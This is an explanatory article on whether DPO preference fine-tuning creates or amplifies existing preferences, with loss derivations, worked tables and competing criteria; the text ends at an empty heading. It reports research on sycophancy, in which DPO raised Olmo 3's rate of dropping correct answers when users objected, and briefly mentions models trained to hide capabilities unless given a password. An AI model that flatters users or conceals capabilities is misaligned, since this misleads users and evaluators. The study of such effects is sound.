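# Does preference fine-tuning with DPO create new preferences or amplify ones the model already has?

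## How DPO trains a model on pairs of answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better than the other. Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. DPO removes the separate reward model and the generating and scoring steps. It computes its loss, the number that training reduces, directly from the pairs.

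Lambert recounts in *Lecture 6* that open-source developers took until about the autumn of 2023 to find data and settings that worked for DPO. The method then spread quickly. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a commentary on one recent training recipe, describes DPO as cheap and stable but acknowledges that it has critics. DPO was still in use in late 2026, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO stage after supervised fine-tuning.

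It is less clear whether DPO gives a model preferences it lacked or strengthens tendencies from earlier training. The answer depends partly on what the loss measures and partly on which model DPO starts from.

### Answers as probabilities

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). For example, an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has probability 0.1. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to any prompt, and it generates an answer by drawing from that distribution one token at a time.

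Multiplying many small probabilities is awkward, so practitioners add their natural logarithms instead. The log-probability of the two-token answer is ln 0.1, or about −2.3. A 100-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.7 has a log-probability of about −36, which is roughly one chance in three thousand trillion. Almost any particular long answer is that improbable, so a log-probability is more informative when compared with another than by itself. If one answer has a log-probability of −40 and another −42, the model makes the first e², or about 7.4, times as probable. The difference of 2 measures, in log-odds, how strongly the model favours the first answer.

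### What comes before DPO

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order of training in more detail than most papers. Olmo 3 is a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Midtraining follows, on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and then a shorter stage on long documents. These stages produce the base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers, and DPO trains it on pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning comes last, with rewards largely from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical result is correct. The team released the checkpoints and the data, so outsiders can compare the same model before and after each stage.

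Not every developer follows this order. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts with distillation (training on another model's outputs), continues with a short DPO run, and then alternates reinforcement learning with short SFT stages.

DPO uses two copies of one model. Training changes one copy and leaves the other, called the reference model, frozen for comparison. In the standard recipe, both copies start as the SFT model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a controlled retraining of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 in which SFT starts from the midtrained model, DPO from the final SFT model, and reinforcement learning from the final DPO model.

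The reference model is usually not the base model, so the phrase "already in the model" is ambiguous. A tendency that exists before DPO may come from pretraining or from SFT. Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model for their dialogue experiment, so they first fine-tuned a base model, Pythia-2.8B, on the chosen answers from the preference data. This meant the model had already been trained to imitate the answers that DPO would favour. For Olmo 3, about 166,000 of the 200,000 prompts in one DPO dataset come from collections that the team had also used for SFT. Even its base model was not trained only on found text, because the team included instruction data and worked reasoning in midtraining. Comparing the DPO model with its reference shows what DPO changed, but separating SFT's contribution from pretraining's also requires a comparison with the base model.

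DPO is also a lighter training stage than SFT by some measures. *WildTrace* (2026), which retrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, used a learning rate eighty times lower for DPO than for SFT, and one pass through the data instead of two. That fits the idea that DPO adjusts what is already in the model, but a low learning rate is weak evidence about how much the model's behaviour changes.

### From a pair to a loss

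A preference pair consists of a prompt, x, and two answers, the chosen one, y_w (w for "winning"), and the rejected one, y_l (l for "losing"). The labels can come from several sources. In the dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues used, each of 170,000 conversations ends in two model-written answers, and a person picked the one they preferred. For a controlled test on film reviews, they used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive text. The Olmo 3 pairs for reasoning models don't record anyone's preference, because nobody judged the individual answers. A large model, Qwen 3 32B, writes every chosen answer and a much smaller one, Qwen 3 0.6B, writes every rejected answer, on the assumption that the larger model is better overall. Ettinger and colleagues report that further SFT on the large model's answers made Olmo 3 worse, while DPO on the same answers paired with bad ones made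 it better, so the useful signal lay in the contrast between the two answers.

To turn labels into a loss, DPO borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that is closely related to chess ratings. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a judge preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

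where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters.

RLHF trains a separate network to supply these scores. Rafailov and colleagues showed, from the closed-form solution of the RLHF objective, that the language model can supply them itself:

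r̂(x, y) = β · log [ π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x under the model being trained, whose adjustable parameters are θ. π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the frozen reference model, and β (beta) is a positive constant that the developer chooses. The implicit reward, r̂, is positive for an answer that training has made more probable, negative for one it has made less probable, and zero for one whose probability hasn't changed. Because it measures change from the reference model, an answer that was already highly probable before training can have an implicit reward of zero.

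Putting the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

L = −E [ log σ( β · log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ) ].

E is the average over all pairs in the dataset. The loss is small when the chosen answer's implicit reward is much higher than the rejected answer's.

In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a business plan. The chosen answer points out a flaw, and the rejected answer praises the plan. The reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −42 and the rejected answer −40, which is 2 higher. The table shows the pair at the start of training and in two possible later states, with beta at 0.1.

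| State of the model in training | Log-prob. of chosen | Log-prob. of rejected | Lean towards chosen | Change in lean | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (same as reference) | −42 | −40 | −2 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −41 | −44 | +3 | +5 | 0.474 |
| Both fall | −45 | −50 | +5 | +7 | 0.403 |

At the start, the two copies of the model are identical, so both ratios equal 1, both logarithms equal 0, and the loss is −ln σ(0) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Every pair starts at this loss, whichever answer the reference model favors. In the second row, the chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 1 and the rejected answer's has fallen by 4. Their implicit rewards are 0.1 and −0.4, a difference of 0.5. Since σ(0.5) ≈ 0.622, the loss is −ln σ(0.5) ≈ 0.474.

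Suppose instead that the reference model had given log-probabilities of −40 for the frank answer and −42 for the flattering one. The loss would again start at 0.693, and the same shift of 5 would again lower it to 0.474. But training would move the lean from +2 to +7, rather than from −2 to +3 as in the table. Training would therefore strengthen the model's existing order here, whereas it reversed the order in the table, even though the losses are identical. This is because the loss depends only on the trained model's lean minus the reference model's lean, multiplied by beta, as the code in Lambert's lecture shows. Determining whether DPO created or amplified a preference therefore requires the reference model's own log-probabilities, not just a falling loss curve.

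Beta sets how far the lean must shift to fit the labels. To give the chosen answer a 90% chance of winning under the formula, the lean has to move by about 22 if beta is 0.1, but only by 4.4 if beta is 0.5. A higher beta therefore keeps the trained model closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising forum posts. Beta values from different recipes are not directly comparable. The OLMo 2 retraining in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* sets beta to 5, but it uses a length-normalised loss that divides each log-probability by the number of tokens. For two answers of 300 tokens, that equals a beta of about 0.017 in the original formula.

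### Three things called a preference

Researchers use the word "preference" for at least three measurable things, none of which implies that a model wants anything. Much confusion about DPO comes from mixing them up.

One kind of preference is a ranking of two finished answers by how probable the model makes each one. The DPO loss uses this ranking, adjusted for the reference model's ranking of the same answers. Measuring the model's ranking requires only its log-probabilities for existing answers, so it doesn't have to generate any text.

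Another is a tendency in what the model writes when sampled. Rafailov and colleagues mostly evaluated DPO this way. On the summarisation task, they sampled summaries from the trained model and had GPT-4 compare them with human-written ones. The DPO model's summaries won about 61% of the time when sampling always took the most probable token. Rankings and sampled tendencies can differ, because a model can rank one answer far above another while almost never producing either. In the last row of the table, the lean towards the frank answer is strongest and the loss is lowest, yet the frank answer is about twenty times less probable than at the start. Both answers have lost probability to answers outside the pair, and the loss does not directly constrain what those are. Lambert warns of this, and notes that in a real DPO run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model, the chosen answers' log-probability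 can drift down while the margin over the rejected answers widens.

A model's answers also express values, such as candour over flattery, or one political position over another. Measuring these requires classifying many answers to many prompts by what they convey. A shift on a single pair is weak evidence of a change in values. If the frank answer about the business plan is also the shorter one, a model that starts to favour it may just be favouring brevity.

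### Why the difference matters for alignment

When a model shows an unwanted tendency, developers need to know which training stage to repair. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They gave the model factual multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then had the user object in eleven wordings of varying force. The model switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed at about 32% after reinforcement learning.

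The preference pairs contained no obvious cause. Only 4% of them had more than one turn, and in the 11 examples where a user corrected a fact, neither answer accepted a false objection. But the rate depended heavily on which model wrote the chosen and rejected answers. It was 35% after training on pairs with Qwen 3 32B's answers as chosen and Qwen 3 0.6B's as rejected, and 0.6% when the labels were swapped.

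The tendency was already present at 12% before DPO, so DPO seems to have strengthened it rather than created it, though the figures don't show whether the 12% came from SFT or pretraining. If DPO mostly strengthens existing tendencies, developers looking for the source of a bad habit should search the SFT and pretraining data. If DPO can create the habit on its own, they also have to audit the preference data, and in this case reading the pairs one by one would have revealed nothing.

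The same uncertainty applies when DPO is used to correct a behaviour. The swapped-label result shows that DPO can nearly eliminate a behaviour on a given test, but the old tendency may only have become improbable under that test's prompts. If so, an unusual prompt or a later round of fine-tuning might bring it back.

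## What counts as creating a preference and what as amplifying one

The rise in Olmo 3's sycophancy from 12% to 32% during DPO looks like a clear case of amplification. Other changes are harder to classify. Suppose a model opposes some policy in one of every 10,000 answers before DPO and in nine of every ten afterwards. Two readers who accept these numbers could still disagree about whether the model already had the tendency. One could conclude that DPO amplified a tendency left over from pretraining. The other could conclude that DPO created it, because nobody would have noticed it in a thousand answers beforehand.

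### How a lean can change

A model's lean is the natural logarithm of the odds of one kind of answer against its alternative. If 60% of a model's answers oppose a plan to close a street to cars and 20% support it, the lean towards opposition is ln(60/20), or about 1.1. A lean of zero means the two kinds of answer are equally common, and a negative lean means support is more common.

DPO amplifies a lean when it pushes the lean further from zero in the same direction. It reverses a lean when it changes the lean's sign. It creates one when the lean was close to zero before training and clearly isn't afterwards. Researchers also speak of creation when a model starts to produce something it practically couldn't before. Training can also weaken a lean without reversing it, though that case causes little dispute.

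We can't tell from a behaviour's frequency whether DPO created a preference or amplified one. Before DPO, each of the three invented models in the table opposes the street closure in 10 of 100,000 answers. After DPO, 90% of each model's answers oppose the closure, 1% support it and 9% take no side, which is a lean of +4.5.

| Model before DPO | Opposed | Supportive | No side taken | Lean towards opposition | What DPO did |
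|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 10 | 99,990 | 0 | −9.2 | Reversal |
| Non-committal, even | 10 | 10 | 99,980 | 0 | Creation |
| Non-committal, tilted | 10 | 1 | 99,989 | +2.3 | Amplification |

The opposed answers became more common by the same factor in every row. The verdicts differ because the models' other answers differed.

Whether DPO created or amplified a preference also depends on which earlier model it is compared with. If a lean is +2 in the base model, −1 after SFT and +3 after DPO, then DPO reversed the lean of its reference model, the SFT model, but also restored and strengthened a lean from pretraining. A claim about amplification therefore has to specify the starting model.

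### Ability and preference

A model that can write a good case for closing the street and a good case against it has both abilities. That doesn't show that it leans either way. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that the two need different measurements. For an ability, more is always better, and the chance of success on a task rises with it:

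P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap, and σ is the same logistic function as in the DPO loss. For what they call a propensity, such as caution or a bias towards one colour, both too much and too little can cause failure. They therefore multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b_low)) · σ(a(b_high − θ)).

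Success is likely only when θ lies between b_low and b_high. In one example from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, a model biased towards red has to pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight bias makes it pick the wrong pot, but if the blue pot holds $200, it can still pick correctly with a much stronger bias. They wrote easy questions so that wrong answers would reflect the bias and not a lack of skill, then shifted the propensities of six model families in both directions. The propensity they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensity and ability together predicted it better than either did alone.

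Many of the preferences that DPO might instil have no correct level, so a criterion based on a range of success rates doesn't always apply to them. Preferences also need a different scale from abilities. Any amount of an ability above zero counts as having some of it, but the zero point of a preference lies between two alternatives, so anyone who claims that a preference was "already there" has to specify which alternative the model favoured. Researchers developed most of their criteria for "already there" to study abilities, and it isn't obvious that any of them works for preferences.

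### Non-zero probability

The most lenient criterion counts a behaviour as already present if the model gives it any probability above zero. Language models turn their internal scores into token probabilities with a function called softmax, whose output is never exactly zero, so every possible answer has some probability. By this criterion, DPO could never create a new behaviour.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call this standard too weak for analysing capabilities. A model with random weights would also meet it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a model might give each particular 100-token essay a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, which is still more than zero, so by this standard pretraining doesn't create anything either. Some sampling software sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero, but then the verdict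 depends on a software setting. The standard fails for preferences for the same reason, since answers on both sides of every question have a probability above zero.

### What a model can reach within a budget

Li and Liu propose a stricter standard, which they call accessible support. It covers the behaviours that a model can practically produce within a stated budget of sampling, search and further training. They call post-training elicitation if it makes these behaviours more reliable, and creation if it adds new ones to the set.

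They distinguish four regimes:

- In demonstration-covered elicitation, the model already produces the behaviour under ordinary sampling and training makes it steadier. They place much of instruction following, formatting and style here.
- In tail reweighting, the behaviour is rare but turns up when someone draws enough samples. Training can make it common, and the large jump in test scores is easy to mistake for a new capability.
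- In barrier-crossing discovery, the model would have to get through a series of improbable intermediate steps, as in a long proof or a task with many tool calls. More sampling isn't enough, and progress depends on search, feedback on partial solutions or information from outside.
- In unsupported regimes, the model never produces the behaviour and the training data contains no example of it, so training has nothing to reinforce.

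An answer that turns up once in 10,000 samples belongs to the tail if the sampling budget is large enough. The chance of seeing it at least once in N samples is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N, which is 1% for 100 samples, 9.5% for 1,000 and 95% for about 30,000. A developer who reads 100 answers would conclude that the behaviour was absent and that DPO created it, while one who searches 30,000 would call the same change amplification. Li and Liu describe accessible support as a diagnostic concept with no unique way of estimating it, whose boundaries depend on the base model, the sampling method, the way of scoring answers and the computing budget. They therefore ask anyone who claims a new capability to specify the mechanism behind the gain. The sensible budget probably depends on the purpose, since a product that answers a million such questions a day would give the one-in-10,000 answer about 100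 times a day.

In this framework, a sudden rise in an answer's frequency isn't evidence that training created a preference. Training that rewards an answer while keeping the model close to its reference adds to the answer's starting log-odds. A rare answer overtakes a common one once this addition exceeds the starting gap between them, which is 9.2 for the supportive model in the table.

Some researchers object that reinforcement learning does create capabilities. Li and Liu agree that it can help create them, but they credit the accompanying search, tools or new information rather than the algorithm itself. Similarly, they argue that when SFT examples come from a better source, they can teach a model behaviours it would never have produced. The same reasoning applies to DPO. When a developer builds pairs from a model's own samples, the model could already produce every chosen answer. The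 pairs for Olmo 3's reasoning models came from two Qwen models, so Olmo 3 may not have been able to produce some of the chosen answers.

This criterion partly applies to preferences. It can show whether a model produces both kinds of answer often enough to compare them. But the result is the same for all three models in the table, because accessible support depends only on the opposed answers, not on how common the supportive ones are.

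### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that post-training mostly brings out what a model already has is older than these definitions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, called it the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

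A smaller result in *LIMA* is more relevant to preferences. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples contained a full or partial refusal of a harmful request, yet the fine-tuned model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. The base model must already have been able to write a refusal, since 13 examples could hardly have taught it from nothing. But the 80% figure can't establish whether the base model already leaned towards refusing without its rate of safe responses to the same prompts.

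Lambert argues more broadly, in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours in the base model. He compares it to Formula 1, where teams start the season with a new chassis and engine and then gain more from months of work on aerodynamics. His example is OLMoE, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions with nearly the same pretraining. He nevertheless rejects the word "superficial". In his view, a few thousand examples can change a model's style, but post-training also produces long chains of reasoning that raise scores on hard mathematics. He thinks *LIMA* drew the wrong lesson from a sound observation.

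*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states the strongest form of the claim, that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability the model never acquired in pretraining. Its evidence is a model that matched OpenAI's o1-preview on reasoning after fine-tuning on 1,000 samples. That result fits the claim, but one success with little data doesn't establish a limit on what more data could do.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples and found that accuracy kept rising with more examples, following a power law. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. They also trained one Llama 3 model on *LIMA*'s 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The *LIMA* model solved 14.7% of the test problems and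 the mathematics model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it rated the *LIMA* model's higher in 84% of cases. Much of the early support for the hypothesis came from such comparisons, which reward style.

Lambert accepts that post-training can teach new skills, and he mentions a mathematics dataset on which performance was still improving at 14 million examples. But he replies that most of the gain came early, and that it is usually safer to assume a model was exposed to a skill in pretraining than that the skill is new.

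*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) raises a different difficulty, which is that a model can contain information and still use it the wrong way round. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions on judging whether German texts were written by people or by AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states could tell the texts apart well, but the models' own answers could not and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made these answers worse on average, but on a second task, judging whether negated statements were true, it corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data improved judgments of newspaper and textbook passages but inverted judgments of chat messages. The information was in the models throughout, and a modest amount of training determined which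 way they used it. If preferences behave like these judgments, a model could have everything needed for a preference before DPO except its direction.

### What prompts and examples can bring out

If post-training only selects among existing behaviours, a good prompt should also elicit them. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) base a criterion on this idea in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They consider it reasonable to say that a model has a capacity if a prompt in ordinary language can consistently evoke it.

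Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had already given evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that such prompts exist. They took answers from a chat version of Llama 2 and checked how highly the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. Most of the remaining tokens were related to style or safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". They then gave base models a system prompt and three worked examples, and on their tests the prompted models matched or beat some models trained with SFT or RLHF.

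These percentages are weaker evidence about preferences than they seem, because at every position the base model was continuing text that the chat model had already written. Once an answer begins "However, closing the street would harm", almost any competent model will keep arguing against the closure. One or two early tokens can determine the entire stance, and Lin and colleagues found that the differences were largest near the start. Their category of safety tokens also includes words that open a refusal, and declining a request is a behavioural preference.

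Lake and colleagues put 434 contested yes-or-no questions to Llama 2 models and collected five answers to each. The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model mostly presented both sides. But when given suitable examples and hints about content, base models could produce answers as similar to a chat model's as the chat model's answers were to each other. Lake and colleagues conclude that alignment captures useful behaviour of the base model without extending it. This is a fair conclusion about ability, although the hints supplied part of the answer. It would be wrong to conclude the same about preference, because the default changed from taking a side to presenting both.

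Prompting can therefore test for a latent preference only if the prompt leaves the choice open. All three models in the table would argue for or against the street closure if instructed to. A more informative test is to ask the neutral question in many wordings, or after examples on unrelated topics. If the one-in-10,000 answer became common when, say, a shopkeeper asked the question, the model would have a latent preference under that condition. Even then, the preference might be for agreeing with shopkeepers rather than against closing streets.

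Failing to bring something out of a model also doesn't prove that it isn't there. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have sometimes drawn latent capabilities out of models long after release. To study this, they trained models to hide certain capabilities unless given a password, so an ordinary prompt can fail to reveal a capability the model has.

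### How much information training has to supply

Another way to distinguish creating from amplifying is to measure how much information the model had to learn from the training data. Bringing out an existing skill should take far less information than teaching a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of this, excess description length (EDL), which comes from the theory of data compression.

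In that theory, encoding a label takes more bits the lower the probability the model gave it. A label with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about 10. Donoway and colleagues explain their measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a model. Alice has a set of questions with their labels, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends the first label in a code based on the model's prediction, both of them train their copies on it, and they move on to the next. By the end, Bob has the trained model, though Alice sent only labels. The total number of bits measures how poorly the model predicted the labels as it trained.

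Some of that surprise is noise that even the trained model can't predict, so EDL subtracts it:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*).

The first term is the total number of bits needed to encode each label yᵢ given its question xᵢ, using the model as it was just before training on that example. In the second term, n is the number of examples and L_test(θ*) is the average number of bits per label that the finished model needs on new examples. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels and the finished model still needs 0.05 bits for each new one, so the second term is 50 bits. If the model almost had the skill before training, the first term might be 60 bits, for an EDL of 10. If it had to learn the skill from scratch, the first term might be 600 bits, for an EDL of 550. If the labels are random, there is nothing general to learn, and the expected EDL is zero.

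Donoway and colleagues report that as the dataset grows, EDL per example falls steadily in elicitation but rises at first in teaching, because the model has to see enough parts of a task before it can generalise. In their experiments, teaching models a related skill first, such as multiplication, reduced the information needed for the target task by a factor of 10 to 100. Training only a small set of weights began to do worse than full fine-tuning at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight for elicitation, and at 1 bit or more for teaching.

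*Bits That Count*, presented at ICML 2026, applies EDL to tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance, while teaching took orders of magnitude more bits. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

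Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure the length of a program instead. The complexity of a task T at a performance level δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level with the model's help:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }.

One restatement of the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or new weights, all compressed. On school mathematics problems, a program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score from below 30% to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. This helps reconcile the hypothesis with Raghavendra and colleagues' results,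 since a short program can provide most of the performance while the last few points require a much longer one.

They also measured how post-training changes the length of the program needed. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on the mathematics problems. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made almost no difference to the score. Some of that drop may have occurred because the post-training data included the training set for the same test. Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so these figures are upper limits. A short program shows that little added information was enough to bring out a skill, but failing to find one doesn't show that the skill was absent.

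Neither measure works well for preferences, because training a new preference can take very little information. If a model can already argue both sides of a question and favors neither, one bit is in principle enough to set a default side. Donoway and colleagues give a similar reason why elicitation takes little information, which is that one example can be enough to identify which of several existing competencies a task calls for. Training could therefore create a preference with so little information that it would count as elicitation by either measure.

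The three models in the table show that counting bits doesn't distinguish creating a preference from amplifying one. Each gives an opposed answer a probability of 1/10,000, so the first "opposed" label takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits, for all of them. That is very little compared with what teaching usually takes, yet one model's preference is reversed, another's is created and the third's is amplified. Task complexity doesn't distinguish these changes either, because a 40-character instruction to oppose every plan takes about 320 bits, and so does one to support every plan.

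Applying EDL directly to DPO would also be difficult. Donoway and colleagues developed it for supervised fine-tuning and say that preference optimisation needs more work. Every pair starts at the same DPO loss, so a bit count based on that loss would start at the same value whether the pair agreed with the reference model's initial preference or contradicted it.

### One rare answer under each criterion

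For preferences, the main criterion has to be the lean, measured on neutral prompts in both the reference model and the base model. Accessible support is also useful, because a lean between two kinds of answer that a model almost never writes may not mean much. In 10,000 samples, for example, each of the non-committal models in the table would write about one opposed answer and at most one or so supportive ones, far too few to tell a lean of 0 from one of +2.3. Someone could fairly say that DPO created a preference in both. Reporting the lean together with how often each kind of answer occurs lets readers judge for themselves. The table below applies each criterion to an opposed answer whose frequency rises from one in 10,000 before DPO to nine in ten after it.

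| Criterion | Measurement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero probability | Whether the answer's probability is above zero | Amplification, as for any behaviour at all |
| Accessible support, budget of 100 samples | 1% chance of seeing the answer | Creation |
| Accessible support, budget of 30,000 samples | 95% chance of seeing the answer | Amplification of a rare behaviour |
| Prompt that requests opposition | Share of answers that comply | Ability already there, no verdict on the preference |
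| Neutral prompts in varied wordings | Whether some wordings make opposition common | Amplification of a latent preference if they do, undecided if they don't |
| Excess description length | Bits absorbed in training, about 13 for the first label | Elicitation, whichever way the model leaned |
| Task complexity | Length of the shortest known program, a few hundred bits | Elicitation, and equally so for the supportive answer |
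| Lean | Log-odds of opposed against supportive answers | Reversal from −9.2, creation from 0, amplification from +2.3 |

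## What the mathematics of the DPO loss allows

The lean is also the quantity that DPO's mathematics describes most directly. Under ideal conditions, which real training doesn't meet, the lean after training equals the lean before it plus an amount that depends on the labels and on beta. DPO then only changes the relative weights of answers that the reference model could already produce. This resembles amplification, although the change can be large enough to turn a one-in-a-million answer into the usual one.

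### The optimum

DPO starts from the RLHF objective. For a prompt x, the model π should earn a high average reward r while staying close to the reference model:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with answers y drawn from π.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over answers sampled from π, and it is zero when the two models are identical.

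A short derivation of the best π appears in a note by Huang, *Characterizing Output Distribution Shift under Preference Tuning under the Bradley-Terry Model*. Since r equals β · log exp(r/β), the two terms of the objective combine into one sum over answers:

−β · Σ π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ].

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the products in the denominator don't add up to 1 across all answers. Dividing each of them by their total, Z(x), fixes that and only adds a constant, β · log Z(x), which doesn't depend on π. The objective is now a constant minus β times a KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best model is

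π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/beta) and rescales the results to add up to 1. An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero. Every other answer keeps some probability as long as the rewards are finite, so training makes unwanted answers less likely without eliminating them. Huang infers that a prompt on which the reference model strongly favours unwanted answers may still elicit them after training.

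### The log-odds rule

Dividing the formula for one answer, a, by the formula for another, b, cancels Z(x). Taking logarithms then gives

log [π*(a | x) / π*(b | x)] = log [π_ref(a | x) / π_ref(b | x)] + ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ) / β.

The new log-odds of response a over response b equal the old log-odds plus 1/beta times the reward gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap depends only on the share p of raters who prefer a to b, and equals ln(p / (1 − p)).

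Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of 1% and the only alternative 99%. The first answer's log-odds are −4.6, so with beta at 0.1 it needs a reward gap of 0.46 to become equally probable, which corresponds to about 61% of raters preferring it. An answer with odds of a million to one against it has log-odds of −13.8 and needs a gap of 1.38, or about 80% of raters. If 90% of raters prefer that answer, it becomes about 3,500 times as probable as the alternative.

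More generally, an answer becomes as likely as the alternative when the raters' odds in its favour equal the model's odds against it before training, raised to the power of beta. At a beta of 0.1, this means taking the tenth root of the model's odds. The table gives the share of raters who have to prefer an answer for it to become as likely as the alternative.

| Model's starting odds against the answer | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.5 | Beta 1 |
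|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 61% | 91% | 99% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 72% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 80% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

To reverse the model's preference at a beta of 1, raters must be at least as lopsided in the other direction. At 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' work, an ordinary majority reverses almost any preference. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) treats the trained model as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior belief and the preference data as the evidence. A beta of 0.1 counts the same evidence ten times, so raters who split four to one supply evidence of 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one.

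The rule adds the same amount wherever the model starts. The three invented models in the street-closure example had leans of −9.2, 0 and +2.3 towards opposition. If 80% of raters prefer the opposed answers, the rule adds 13.9 to each lean and produces +4.7, +13.9 and +16.2. The same labels therefore reverse one preference, create another and amplify the third. "DPO only reweights" is true of all three, so it can't settle which of these happened. (The rule strictly applies to single answers. It carries over to kinds of answer if all answers of a kind earn the same reward, and otherwise the best-rewarded ones count for more.)

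The rule also does not favour strengthening a model's existing leanings over weakening them. In one synthetic experiment, Won and colleagues sharpened or flattened a random reference distribution to create target distributions, and built preference data to match. DPO came closer to the target than the other losses they tried, across different degrees of sharpening and flattening.

### Every pair starts with the same weight

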